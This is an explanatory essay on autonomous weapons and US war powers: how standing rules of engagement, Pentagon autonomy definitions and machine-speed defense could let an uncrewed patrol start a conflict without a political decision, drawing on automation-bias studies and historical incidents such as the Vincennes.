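# Autonomous weapons and the decision to use force: standing orders, machine-speed escalation and legislative control

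## What does it mean for force to begin without a fresh decision?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most public argument about these weapons is about their use in a war already under way, particularly whether they can tell soldiers from civilians and who is responsible for a mistake. But even before a war begins, a government can place autonomous weapons near a rival's forces and leave them there under orders written in advance. The first shots between the two states may then come on a day when no official has decided to start shooting. In the United States, where the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, this raises the question of who authorized the fighting, and when.

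### The patrol and its chain of decisions

In a hypothetical case, ten armed, uncrewed US Navy boats patrol a contested strait. The United States is at peace with the state on the far shore. The boats operate under standing orders to fire on any craft that shows hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. For eighteen days nothing happens. On the nineteenth night, a small fast craft turns toward the nearest boat and keeps coming. The boat's software classifies the approach as hostile intent, and the boat fires.

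Several people made decisions that led to that shot. The president, or the secretary of defense acting for the president, authorized the mission and accepted some risk of a clash. Military staffs and lawyers then wrote the rules on when the boats may fire. Because no crew would be aboard to interpret those rules, engineers had to turn "hostile intent" into things a sensor can measure, such as speed, heading and distance. A fleet commander deployed the boats, choosing the week and the stretch of water. The last step was activation, in which a person switches a weapon into a mode that allows it to fire by itself.

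On a crewed boat, the captain would still have to decide whether to engage this particular craft now, and could hold fire even with permission to shoot. The captain has to judge what the craft is, what the people aboard mean to do, and whether a warning or turning away would serve as well as a shot. The captain may also know things that no rule mentions, such as that the two governments opened talks on Tuesday or that smugglers run this route on moonless nights.

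When the boats run in autonomous mode, part of the captain's decision is made in advance. Staff officers and engineers decided weeks before which kinds of behavior justify fire, and whoever activated the boats adopted their judgment. No human judges the particular craft, so no one can choose to hold fire when firing is permitted.

How much is lost without a fresh decision depends on the time between activation and the shot. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defenses when incoming missiles are already on the radar knows roughly what the weapon will shoot at. The officer who activated the patrol nineteen days earlier knew nothing about the craft it would fire on.

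### What the Pentagon means by "autonomous"

The American definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that sets policy for these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, points out that the definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and have little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

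The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The software may still find and track possible targets, rank them, and time the shot. A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class of target, such as a model of tank. Suppose an officer ashore marks six craft leaving a harbor and sends the boats after them. The officer has selected the targets, so the boats are acting as semi-autonomous weapons. An order to fire on any craft that shows hostile intent only describes a class, so the boats carrying it out select the targets themselves, which makes them autonomous. The Pentagon's distinction therefore depends on whether a person selects the targets or only describes them, which is also the point where the patrol's chain of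 human decisions ends.

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a human watches and can stop, but does not have to approve shot by shot. The Congressional Research Service contrasts such systems with full autonomy, but the directive's glossary classes them as autonomous weapons because they too can pick and engage targets without operator input once activated. The glossary requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. That delay may hardly matter in the middle of a long battle. Between two states at peace, however, one burst of fire may be enough to start the fighting, even if the supervisor stops the system before a second.

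The same boat could fall into all of these categories in one night. It would be semi-autonomous while an officer picks its targets, operator-supervised while the officer only watches, and autonomous once jamming cuts the radio link and nobody can intervene. The directive applies the approval rules for autonomous systems to weapons with more than one mode.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch both use variants of the Pentagon's definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. The article adds that the definition is broad enough to include unremarkable systems that have existed for decades. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for a still broader definition. It would count the software that fuses sensor feeds,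 selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself, whatever drone or missile delivers the force.

None of these definitions makes autonomy unlawful or even forbidden by policy. The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defense policy, takes this view further. It proposes that people stop describing humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, because these terms imply a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. The essay argues that humans exercise judgment when they authorize force, before anyone deploys the weapon.

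The patrol could well meet that standard, because people decided how, when, where and why the boats would be used. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or seek more input from an operator. But it sets no maximum interval between activation and firing, so it allows a month-long patrol if the commander intends one. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some defensive systems. They approve the weapon, its intended targets and its intended setting, but not a fight with a particular country.

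These definitions may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase about human judgment. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or curtailed the human judgment of commanders and operators. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing over what an update should contain.

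As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the department met its September 3 deadline, and the definitions given here are from the 2023 text. A statute requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, so they should learn of a new version even if the public does not. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganizing around autonomous weapons. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on guidance for setting up a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

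### Starting a fight and fighting one

International lawyers distinguish the rules on the resort to force, a state's first use of armed force against another, from the rules on conduct once fighting has begun. If the patrol's boats fired during a declared war, the political decision to fight would already have been made, and the legal questions would be about conduct, namely whether the target was military and whether the harm to civilians was excessive. In peacetime, a shot from the same boat running the same software may start the conflict.

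In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks retells a story from a *New York Times* blog. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their common border in the snow, each side accompanied by a tracked robot with a machine gun. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires a rifle. The Russian robot registers the gunshots as an attack. In less than a second, both robots fire on the human targets, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or wounded. The blog post was mostly about weapons in ongoing wars, but Deeks saw that its opening also raised the question of whether autonomous systems might lead states into armed conflict in the first place.

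The scenario is fictional and doesn't show how likely such an event is. Nervous soldiers with rifles could also have started shooting after that accident, but the robots remove the time in which a sergeant might have seen someone sprawled in the snow and shouted to hold fire. The story is mainly useful for identifying who decided what. Commanders on both sides chose to send armed robots on patrol, and somebody chose how the robots would respond to gunfire. Nobody in either capital decided that Estonia and Russia should exchange fire that morning. Neither robot need have malfunctioned in the engineer's sense, since the Russian one may have applied its rule exactly as written to a gunshot that wasn't an attack.

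Software can also influence the decision to use force without making it. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, distinguish programs that inform leaders from programs that respond by themselves. A program that informs leaders might estimate how likely another state's preparations are to turn into an attack, or compare the harm from waiting with the harm from striking a rival that never meant to attack. A president who reads such an estimate still decides, but may defer to the program because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. The president may also be unable to find out why the program reached its answer.

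Automated self-defense gives the program a direct part in the decision to use force. In 2018 Deeks and colleagues expected this to happen first in cyber operations, where a defense might strike back at the attacking computers before any person could react. They wrote that the automated military defenses of the time tended to be fixed systems that only reacted to incoming threats. They expected machine learning to spread automated responses to many more settings, through systems that could counterattack and use a country's whole armed forces.

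The patrol is a form of automated self-defense, but it already goes beyond fixed defensive systems because its boats move through disputed water and fire based on what another vessel seems about to do. The line between automated self-defense and advisory software can still blur. If a screen ashore reads "hostile" and an officer has four seconds to press a button, the officer formally makes the decision, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects the officer's own judgment.

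### Who decides on war in the United States

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents have often used force without a declaration or a statute, and lawyers have long disputed how far they may do so. Congress tried to regulate the practice in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution, passed over President Nixon's veto. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing US armed forces into hostilities or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. If Congress has not declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of introducing the forces. The president must then end their use within 60 days of the report, or of the date it was due, unless Congress declares war, authorizes the operation, extends the period or cannot meet because of an attack on the country.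 The president may take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. All these duties depend on someone introducing armed forces into actual or imminent hostilities. In the patrol case, the president sent boats into a quiet strait on the first day, and fighting began on the nineteenth.

### The missing decision

People made many decisions that led the boat to fire, but none of those people looked at the available information about that craft and decided that the United States should use force against it that night.

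A crewed boat under the same orders might also have fired without a political decision. Its captain, a naval officer, has no power over war and peace and would have had no time to call Washington in a fast encounter. Autonomy therefore did not create the lack of a political decision, but on a crewed boat the captain's judgment partly makes up for it, because one responsible person looks at the actual event and can refuse to fire. When the boats are in autonomous mode, nobody at any level makes a decision about the event itself.

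This loss is arguably small. Orders drafted in calm conditions with lawyers present may be wiser than a frightened 26-year-old's reflexes. The president sent the boats knowing they could fire, which looks like a decision to accept any shooting the rules allowed. Replacing captains also changes little if they nearly always fire when their orders permit it.

The reply is that the people who wrote the orders were deciding about situations they could only imagine, and that a mistake in their rule can be repeated on every boat that uses it. Captains may interpret the same ambiguous approach differently, but shared software will tend to classify it the same way on every boat. The reply becomes stronger as the orders age and conditions in the strait differ more from those their authors imagined. It is also stronger in peacetime than in war, because a wrong shot can then start a conflict that neither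 government wanted.

How much the missing decision matters therefore depends partly on how often people in the captain's position hold fire when they are allowed to shoot, and how often they are right to. It also depends on whether an order given on the first day can legally count as the decision to use force on the nineteenth day, and whether the person who gave it had the legal power to make that decision alone.

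## How much time is there for a human to decide?

The usual argument for letting weapons fire without human approval is that some attacks are over before anyone can judge them. It is sound for some weapons and kinds of attack, but people often apply it to decisions that could wait.

### The military case for speed

Navies accepted automatic fire for missile defense decades ago. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defenses since at least the 1980s. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find targets by radar, assess the threat and fire by itself. Crews switch such systems to automatic mode when missiles may be coming in too fast to handle one by one, though Scharre says they have seldom done so in conflicts.

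A saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive at once from several directions, leaves even less time for each decision. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, approving one shot at each of twenty missiles takes 100 seconds. Jamming can cut the link between an uncrewed weapon and its operator, so an enemy can easily disable a weapon that stops fighting whenever it loses contact. In a cyberattack, hostile software may do its damage before anyone reads the alert.

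Militaries also worry about falling behind. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. A government that dislikes automatic fire might adopt it anyway because it expects its rival to.

These arguments lead to different conclusions. Saturation leaves no time to approve each shot, but a captain who sees twenty missiles on radar can still make one decision to switch on the defenses against all of them. Jamming is more a problem of communication than of speed, since even an operator with an hour to spare cannot approve a shot over a dead link. Losing the link may be a good reason to let the weapon carry on alone in wartime, but in peacetime it could withdraw or fire only at missiles coming toward it.

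### Where "hyperwar" comes from

Much of the debate about speed uses the word "hyperwar", which John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, popularized in a 2017 article. MeriTalk (2018) traces the term back to at least World War II, when it referred to fighting in several theaters at once. The US Air Force colonel Richard Szafranski also used it before Allen and Husain, in a chapter title in *Battlefield of the Future*, a collection on 21st-century warfare.

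Allen and Husain redefined hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. In an interview with C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said commanders would still supply the intent, while machines could carry out much of the war. He said keeping too much human control would leave a force vulnerable to faster opponents, but giving up too much of it too soon would compromise safety.

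However, Husain said that "choosing to initiate hostilities is a decision that rests with" humans, and that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in times of overt peace. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that machines would launch the opening cyberattacks in a war between major powers. Deeks later addressed this problem in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She says states may come to see autonomy as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other forms of hyperwar, and may in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine.

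### Thirty seconds, 200 seconds and a day

The time before an attack arrives is its distance divided by its speed. The examples below assume a straight approach at constant speed.

| Approaching object | Speed | Distance when detected | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 1,000 meters per second | 30 kilometers | 30 seconds |
| The same missile, detected earlier | 1,000 meters per second | 300 kilometers | 300 seconds |
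| Drone | 50 meters per second | 10 kilometers | 200 seconds |
| Fast boat | 20 meters per second | 3 kilometers | 150 seconds |

A defender has less time than this to decide, because the interceptor needs time to reach its target. Suppose a ship's crew wants to hit the first missile when it is 10 kilometers away, using an interceptor that also travels at 1,000 meters per second. The missile reaches that point after 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, which leaves 10 seconds for the decision. If the crew wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, it has to fire even sooner. Using the same interceptor to hit the drone when it is 2 kilometers away leaves 158 seconds.

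An officer already watching the screen could respond within 10 seconds, but a senior commander elsewhere would first need to be told what is happening. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the war against Iran, the US military used its Maven Smart System to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes, when it once took hours or days. That is still too slow for the first missile, but it might be fast enough for the drone.

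Reaching the president takes longer unless a system exists to do it quickly. The United States maintains one for nuclear attack, and Scharre says that leaders warned of incoming missiles have minutes to decide. By default, no such system exists for a patrol boat that encounters a small craft. Congress is slower still because both chambers must meet and vote. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Congress took about a day to declare war, nearly 3,000 times as long as the 30 seconds in the missile example.

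No legislature could therefore approve an individual defensive shot, whether a sailor or a computer fires it. But someone could decide earlier. The patrol in the strait spent eighteen quiet days on station, and officials had still more time before it sailed. A rule that requires a political decision in advance would not delay a shot in those last 30 seconds.

### Interception and counterattack

The 30-second limit applies to stopping the missile. Striking the launcher will not stop a missile already in flight, so that decision can usually wait until the ship has defended itself and someone has worked out who fired and why. Attacking a third party, such as an ally of the attacker who supplied the missile, is even less urgent.

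There are exceptions. A launcher with more missiles ready may fire again within a minute, and a mobile one may drive away and hide. A government may also fear that a first strike will destroy the forces it needs to retaliate. Scharre describes this pressure in nuclear planning. The United States and Russia have built arsenals intended to survive a first strike, but such a strike could still badly weaken either side, so both have a reason to launch on warning. Even in that extreme case, leaders have minutes to decide. It is hard to see why they should have less time when deciding whether to retaliate for an attack on one ship.

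The same distinction applies to cyberattacks. A system may have to block hostile traffic or disconnect a threatened network automatically. Deeks, as UVA Law reports, gives the example of a system that would counterattack. It would respond to an attack on military installations by setting off implants, already hidden in the attacker's computers, that cause physical damage. If the attacker had routed the operation through a hospital's or a neutral country's computers, an automatic response against the apparent source could hit the wrong party.

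Interception can also be a terrible mistake. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. But a defense that fires only at objects approaching it at a missile's speed could start a war in far fewer ways than a system that may also strike launchers on another state's territory.

The patrol's shot resembles interception because the approaching craft is itself the possible threat, but the craft may have people aboard, while the boat does not. With 150 seconds, the boat could broadcast a warning, turn away and alert an officer ashore. If the officer is slow to respond and the craft is hostile, the Navy loses a machine. This restraint has a military drawback, since a rival who learns that the boats never fire can ram or capture them, and larger ships nearby may depend on them for protection. The need for speed could still justify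 automatic fire at a missile, or perhaps at a craft seconds from a collision, but it does not justify sending the other nine boats against the craft's home port.

### What an approval in seconds is worth

One compromise is to have a person approve each shot, however quickly. If automation bias is strong enough, that person may not really be deciding anything. Researchers have measured this bias in several experiments, mostly with civilians.

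*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. In rounds with advice, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice was attributed to AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with some, and 16 percent among those with the most. Some of these changes corrected wrong answers, so the figures measure the advice's influence, not how often it led to errors.

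Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' modelled estimates were about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the civilians, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

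The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the trial counts, the figure seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice. The result on wrong advice is encouraging for military training, although the cadets were taking a survey for course credit and were not tired or in danger.

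Other experiments found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes disagreed with them at random half the time. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgment in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

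Participants in that study could take as long as they liked to answer, so time pressure doesn't explain the result. They had nothing left to check because the image reappeared without its marking. Cadets in the easier rounds could compare a wing or a tail with the guide, and they mostly kept their correct answers. An officer ashore who sees only the word "hostile" on a screen is in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of the cadets, even with several minutes to respond.

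Time pressure has a less certain effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. They changed their own answers in 17.7 percent of trials after 2 seconds and 14.8 percent after 10. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times, but not significantly more at 2 seconds. The system made only two errors per time condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

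Hua and colleagues also found that people helped by the system were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for the system alone. The people let many of its errors through and overruled some of its correct answers. Adding a hurried human can therefore make a good system less accurate without catching most of its mistakes.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced readers. Better design may help more. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed AI advice less when they judged first and saw the advice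 only if it contradicted them. But judging first takes time, and the operator needs access to the original sensor data.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had time to check other evidence when a warning system reported five American missiles. According to Scharre, Petrov distrusted the new system, thought a five-missile attack made no sense, and called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. An approval can be a real decision if the person has a few minutes and a second source of information, but an approval given in four seconds from one screen mostly just records who pressed the button.

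### Control before deployment

If last-second approval is worth so little, the War on the Rocks essay has a stronger case that human judgment belongs before deployment. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, the retired Army general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense company, warn that the final click to approve a strike can become a "ritual". They were responding to a July 2026 House bill on human control of autonomous weapons. The bill exempts defenses against incoming weapons. In their example, a commander authorizes a system to attack enemy armored vehicles in a defined area for one hour, and sets the required confidence and the conditions for stopping. They argue that another person's click just before the strike may add nothing to the commander's judgment.

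They also point out that people are poor at identifying targets. A retired general told them that tank gunners could be rated ready for battle after identifying 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

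In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler likewise argues that a commander who sets limits in advance delegates the execution of an attack but keeps responsibility for it. He worries about commanders who become passive and treat the machine's output as moral cover. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) extend that worry to national leaders, who may defer to AI because they mistake its fluent output for careful reasoning. The drone experiment provides some support for this, since participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their judgments.

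The argument for early control is persuasive for the tank example, but that example is set in a war. The commander already knows who the enemy is, and little is likely to change within an hour. Neither is true of the patrol in the strait. A high score at recognizing vehicles would be little help there, because the hard part is predicting what the craft will do.

People can follow some ambiguous guidance. Scharre's example is to use force to defend yourself, "but don't start a war", which a captain can apply to a situation nobody foresaw. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. His interviewer suggested that language models can already take in much more context than older automated systems. If so, software might eventually handle such an order better than a fixed rule based on speed and distance would, but the commander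 who gave it would be less able to predict when the boats would fire.

Commanders could at least keep the orders current by requiring an officer to read the overnight intelligence each morning before renewing the patrol's authority to fire. If no renewal arrived, the boats would be limited to missile defense. A craft would still close on a boat in 150 seconds, but the last human judgment would be hours old instead of nineteen days old.

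## How do standing rules of engagement allow force without a political decision?

The patrol's order to fire on any craft that shows hostile intent is much like the one American warships abroad already follow, in peace as well as in war. That order comes from the standing rules of engagement, the permanent orders on when US forces may use force. Under these rules, a captain may fire on another state's forces without anyone in Washington deciding to start a fight.

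### The 2005 instruction

The standing rules appear in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, CJCSI 3121.01B, dated June 13, 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released the text, without its secret passages, in response to a records request. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, the military first published standing rules in 1994 and last updated them in 2005. The Joint Staff still listed the instruction in January 2026, though it predates the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons by seven years.

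The US secretary of defense approves the standing rules of engagement, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them. They bind US commanders and forces in every operation outside US territory and territorial seas, including routine ones, and they stay in force until someone rescinds them. Lower commands then adapt them to a region or mission. Just Security quotes Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine levels of command that may add detail before soldiers receive the rules on a pocket card.

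The instruction describes the rules as "permissive in nature". Abroad, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic available for the mission unless a rule restricts it or requires approval from the secretary or a combatant commander, usually the four-star officer in charge of a region. Under the separate rules that mostly cover forces at home, a commander needs the secretary's consent to use any weapon those rules do not approve. Once the Pentagon has approved and fielded an autonomous boat, a fleet commander would apparently need no further permission under the permissive rules to use it, unless one of their secret passages requires higher approval for such weapons.

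### Self-defense as a right and a duty

Under the instruction, unit commanders always have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever their mission. This unit self-defense also covers other US forces in the vicinity, so a destroyer's captain may fire at a craft that threatens a different American ship. Because self-defense is an obligation as well as a right, a captain who holds fire and loses the ship may have to answer for not firing.

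Much therefore depends on the definitions, which are in an unclassified part of the instruction called Enclosure A:

- A hostile act is an "attack or other use of force" against the country, its military, or people and property that officials have designated. Force used directly to "preclude or impede" the military's mission or duties counts too.
- Hostile intent is the "threat of imminent use of force" against any of these, and includes a threat of force to impede the mission.
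- Whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", and people at any level may make that judgment. The definition adds: "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

These definitions cover more than an attack that is seconds away. Suppose a fishing crew from the far shore throws a net to foul the propeller of one of the patrol's boats. The crew has arguably used force to impede the mission, which is a hostile act even though nobody has attacked the United States in the usual sense. Force used to stop the recovery of vital government property is also a hostile act, so physically preventing the patrol from retrieving a broken-down boat could qualify.

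The instruction also limits the response. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues. The force may be greater than what provoked it and should be enough to "respond decisively". But its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires. A commander may pursue attackers only if they continue to attack or threaten to attack.

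For encounters at sea, commanders must judge hostile intent from intelligence, the political and military situation and what the other side's equipment can do. The instruction gives examples of threatening behavior, which the Pentagon withheld, but warns that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The 2005 text was clearly written for a person to apply, and it also states that rules of engagement can never replace a commander's sound judgment.

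### What the Stark and the Vincennes cost

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show the danger of misjudging hostile intent. In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew knew about the jet and had radioed it, but Iraq was not an enemy and its aircraft often flew over the Gulf, so the officers did not treat this one as a threat. The ship never fired in its own defense. Navy investigators concluded that the rules had been adequate because the captain already had the authority to defend the ship.

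The Pentagon revised its rules of engagement for the Persian Gulf to stress that a captain did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for a fighter, got no reply to their radio warnings, and believed it was descending toward the ship when it was climbing. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

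Looser rules do not fully explain the second disaster. The Vincennes was in a gunfight, its crew misread their instruments, and both captains had the authority to fire on hostile intent. After the Stark, it was mostly the emphasis that changed, giving captains more reason to fear waiting too long than firing by mistake. Under the 2005 instruction, commanders deciding whether to fire on an aircraft should ask whether it might be civilian, in distress, hijacked or flown by a defector. A crew with several minutes can ask these questions but may still get the answers wrong.

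If an uncrewed boat waits too long to fire, usually only a machine is lost, but firing too soon could be as deadly as it was in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. An uncrewed patrol should therefore need stronger evidence of hostile intent than a frigate before it fires, but the unclassified definitions of hostile intent are the same for both.

Political pressure in Washington now favors looser rules. In a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, which Just Security criticizes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an end to "stupid rules of engagement". He repeated the phrase at a news conference on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) called the remarks concerning because the department had weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to ensure that US forces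 obey the laws of war. Officials can also widen what counts as a threat without changing the 2005 text. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on new guidance for bases in the United States that treats unauthorized drone surveillance of designated facilities as a threat and lets commanders engage drones beyond the fence line. That guidance does not apply to a patrol abroad, but a similar change there could make a craft a target for merely watching the boats.

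### Where officials still decide

Civilian officials keep some decisions. Commanders adjust the rules for a mission with the instruction's numbered "supplemental measures". Measures 001 to 099 need the secretary's approval. Combatant commanders or their subordinates may use most of the rest unless someone higher up withholds them. Within the department, only the secretary may approve operations to intercept shipping. So a commander needs the secretary's permission to begin stopping and searching merchant ships, but not to sink a boat that seems about to attack.

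Reporting requirements are similarly unbalanced. Commanders who tighten rules that the secretary approved must notify the secretary as soon as practicable, but those who leave self-defense at its default have no change to report.

Another decision is whether to declare a force hostile. Once a force is declared hostile, US forces may attack it on identification alone. If someone declared the far shore's navy hostile, the patrol would need to recognize whose craft it was seeing rather than judge what the craft was doing. Such a declaration looks much more like a decision to go to war, so it matters who can make it. The Department of Defense withheld the paragraph that covers this, and the public text refers only to "appropriate authority".

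Officials have their greatest influence over where forces go. In a sample order in the instruction, two fictional countries, Purple and Yellow, are fighting on their border, and US forces must stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. At that distance they are unlikely to meet anyone who might threaten them. In a later sample order, US forces must find the forces of a third country, Orange, keep them in sight and warn them off by all means "short of armed force". This order forbids force as a means of doing the job, but it puts ships where they are likely to need force in self-defense, which they keep the right to use. If an Orange captain answered the warning by aiming a missile, an American captain could fire.

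### From a deployment to a fight

A fight can begin after the president sends forces near an adversary, for reasons that may have nothing to do with starting a war. If the adversary attacks, or seems about to, the local commander responds in self-defense. The other side may then retaliate against the same forces, which gives those forces a new reason to fire. Congress does not have to vote at any point, and the president need not make a second decision.

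In *Legally Sliding into War*, published in Just Security in March 2021, law professor Rebecca Ingber argued that the United States was sliding into conflict with Iran and its allied militias "one legally-rationalized strike at a time". US troops were in Iraq and Syria for other purposes, and their presence made them targets. Her fullest example is al Shabab, an armed group in Somalia. Officials had debated for years whether the whole group counted as part of the enemy in the war against al Qaeda, and had decided that only certain leaders did. In 2016 American aircraft struck its fighters anyway. The Pentagon said that the group's legal status had not changed and that the strikes were in self-defense, to protect US and African Union troops from an imminent threat.

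Months later, the Obama administration declared al Shabab an "associated force" of al Qaeda, which in its view brought the group under the 2001 law in which Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. From then on, US forces could target any member, whether or not that person threatened anyone. Ingber suggests that the earlier strikes made the declaration easier because it no longer made much practical difference, though she allows that new intelligence may have played a part. Relying on self-defense let US forces begin fighting while officials were still unsure whether they could lawfully fight the group as a whole, but the sequence of events does not prove that it caused the wider war.

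Ingber's later paper, *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo* (2024), places decision-makers on a spectrum. Congress is at one end, slow but public and open to many views. The president is in the middle, since a decision that reaches the White House normally passes through the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies first. The commander in the field is at the other end, acting fastest and consulting the fewest people. The patrol would extend this spectrum one step further, because even the commander in the field would not consider the particular craft.

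Presidents order some self-defense strikes themselves. Ingber notes that the president reportedly ordered the strikes on Iran-aligned groups in early 2024, after an attack in Jordan killed three American soldiers. The self-defense doctrine therefore causes two problems for Congress. It lets a junior officer fire without asking anyone, which is often unavoidable, and it gives a president who has plenty of time to ask Congress a reason not to.

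The war with Iran shows how broadly the term "self-defense" can be applied. According to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on May 7, and US forces intercepted the attacks and responded with "self-defense strikes". CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* reports that the strikes hit two ports, a month into a ceasefire. Iran instead accused the United States of breaking the truce by hitting ships and civilian areas, according to Kyiv Post's *US Strikes Iranian Targets After Attack on Navy Destroyers*. Ceder (2026) reported in *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire* that more self-defense strikes on May 25 hit missile sites and boats that the military said were trying to lay mines.

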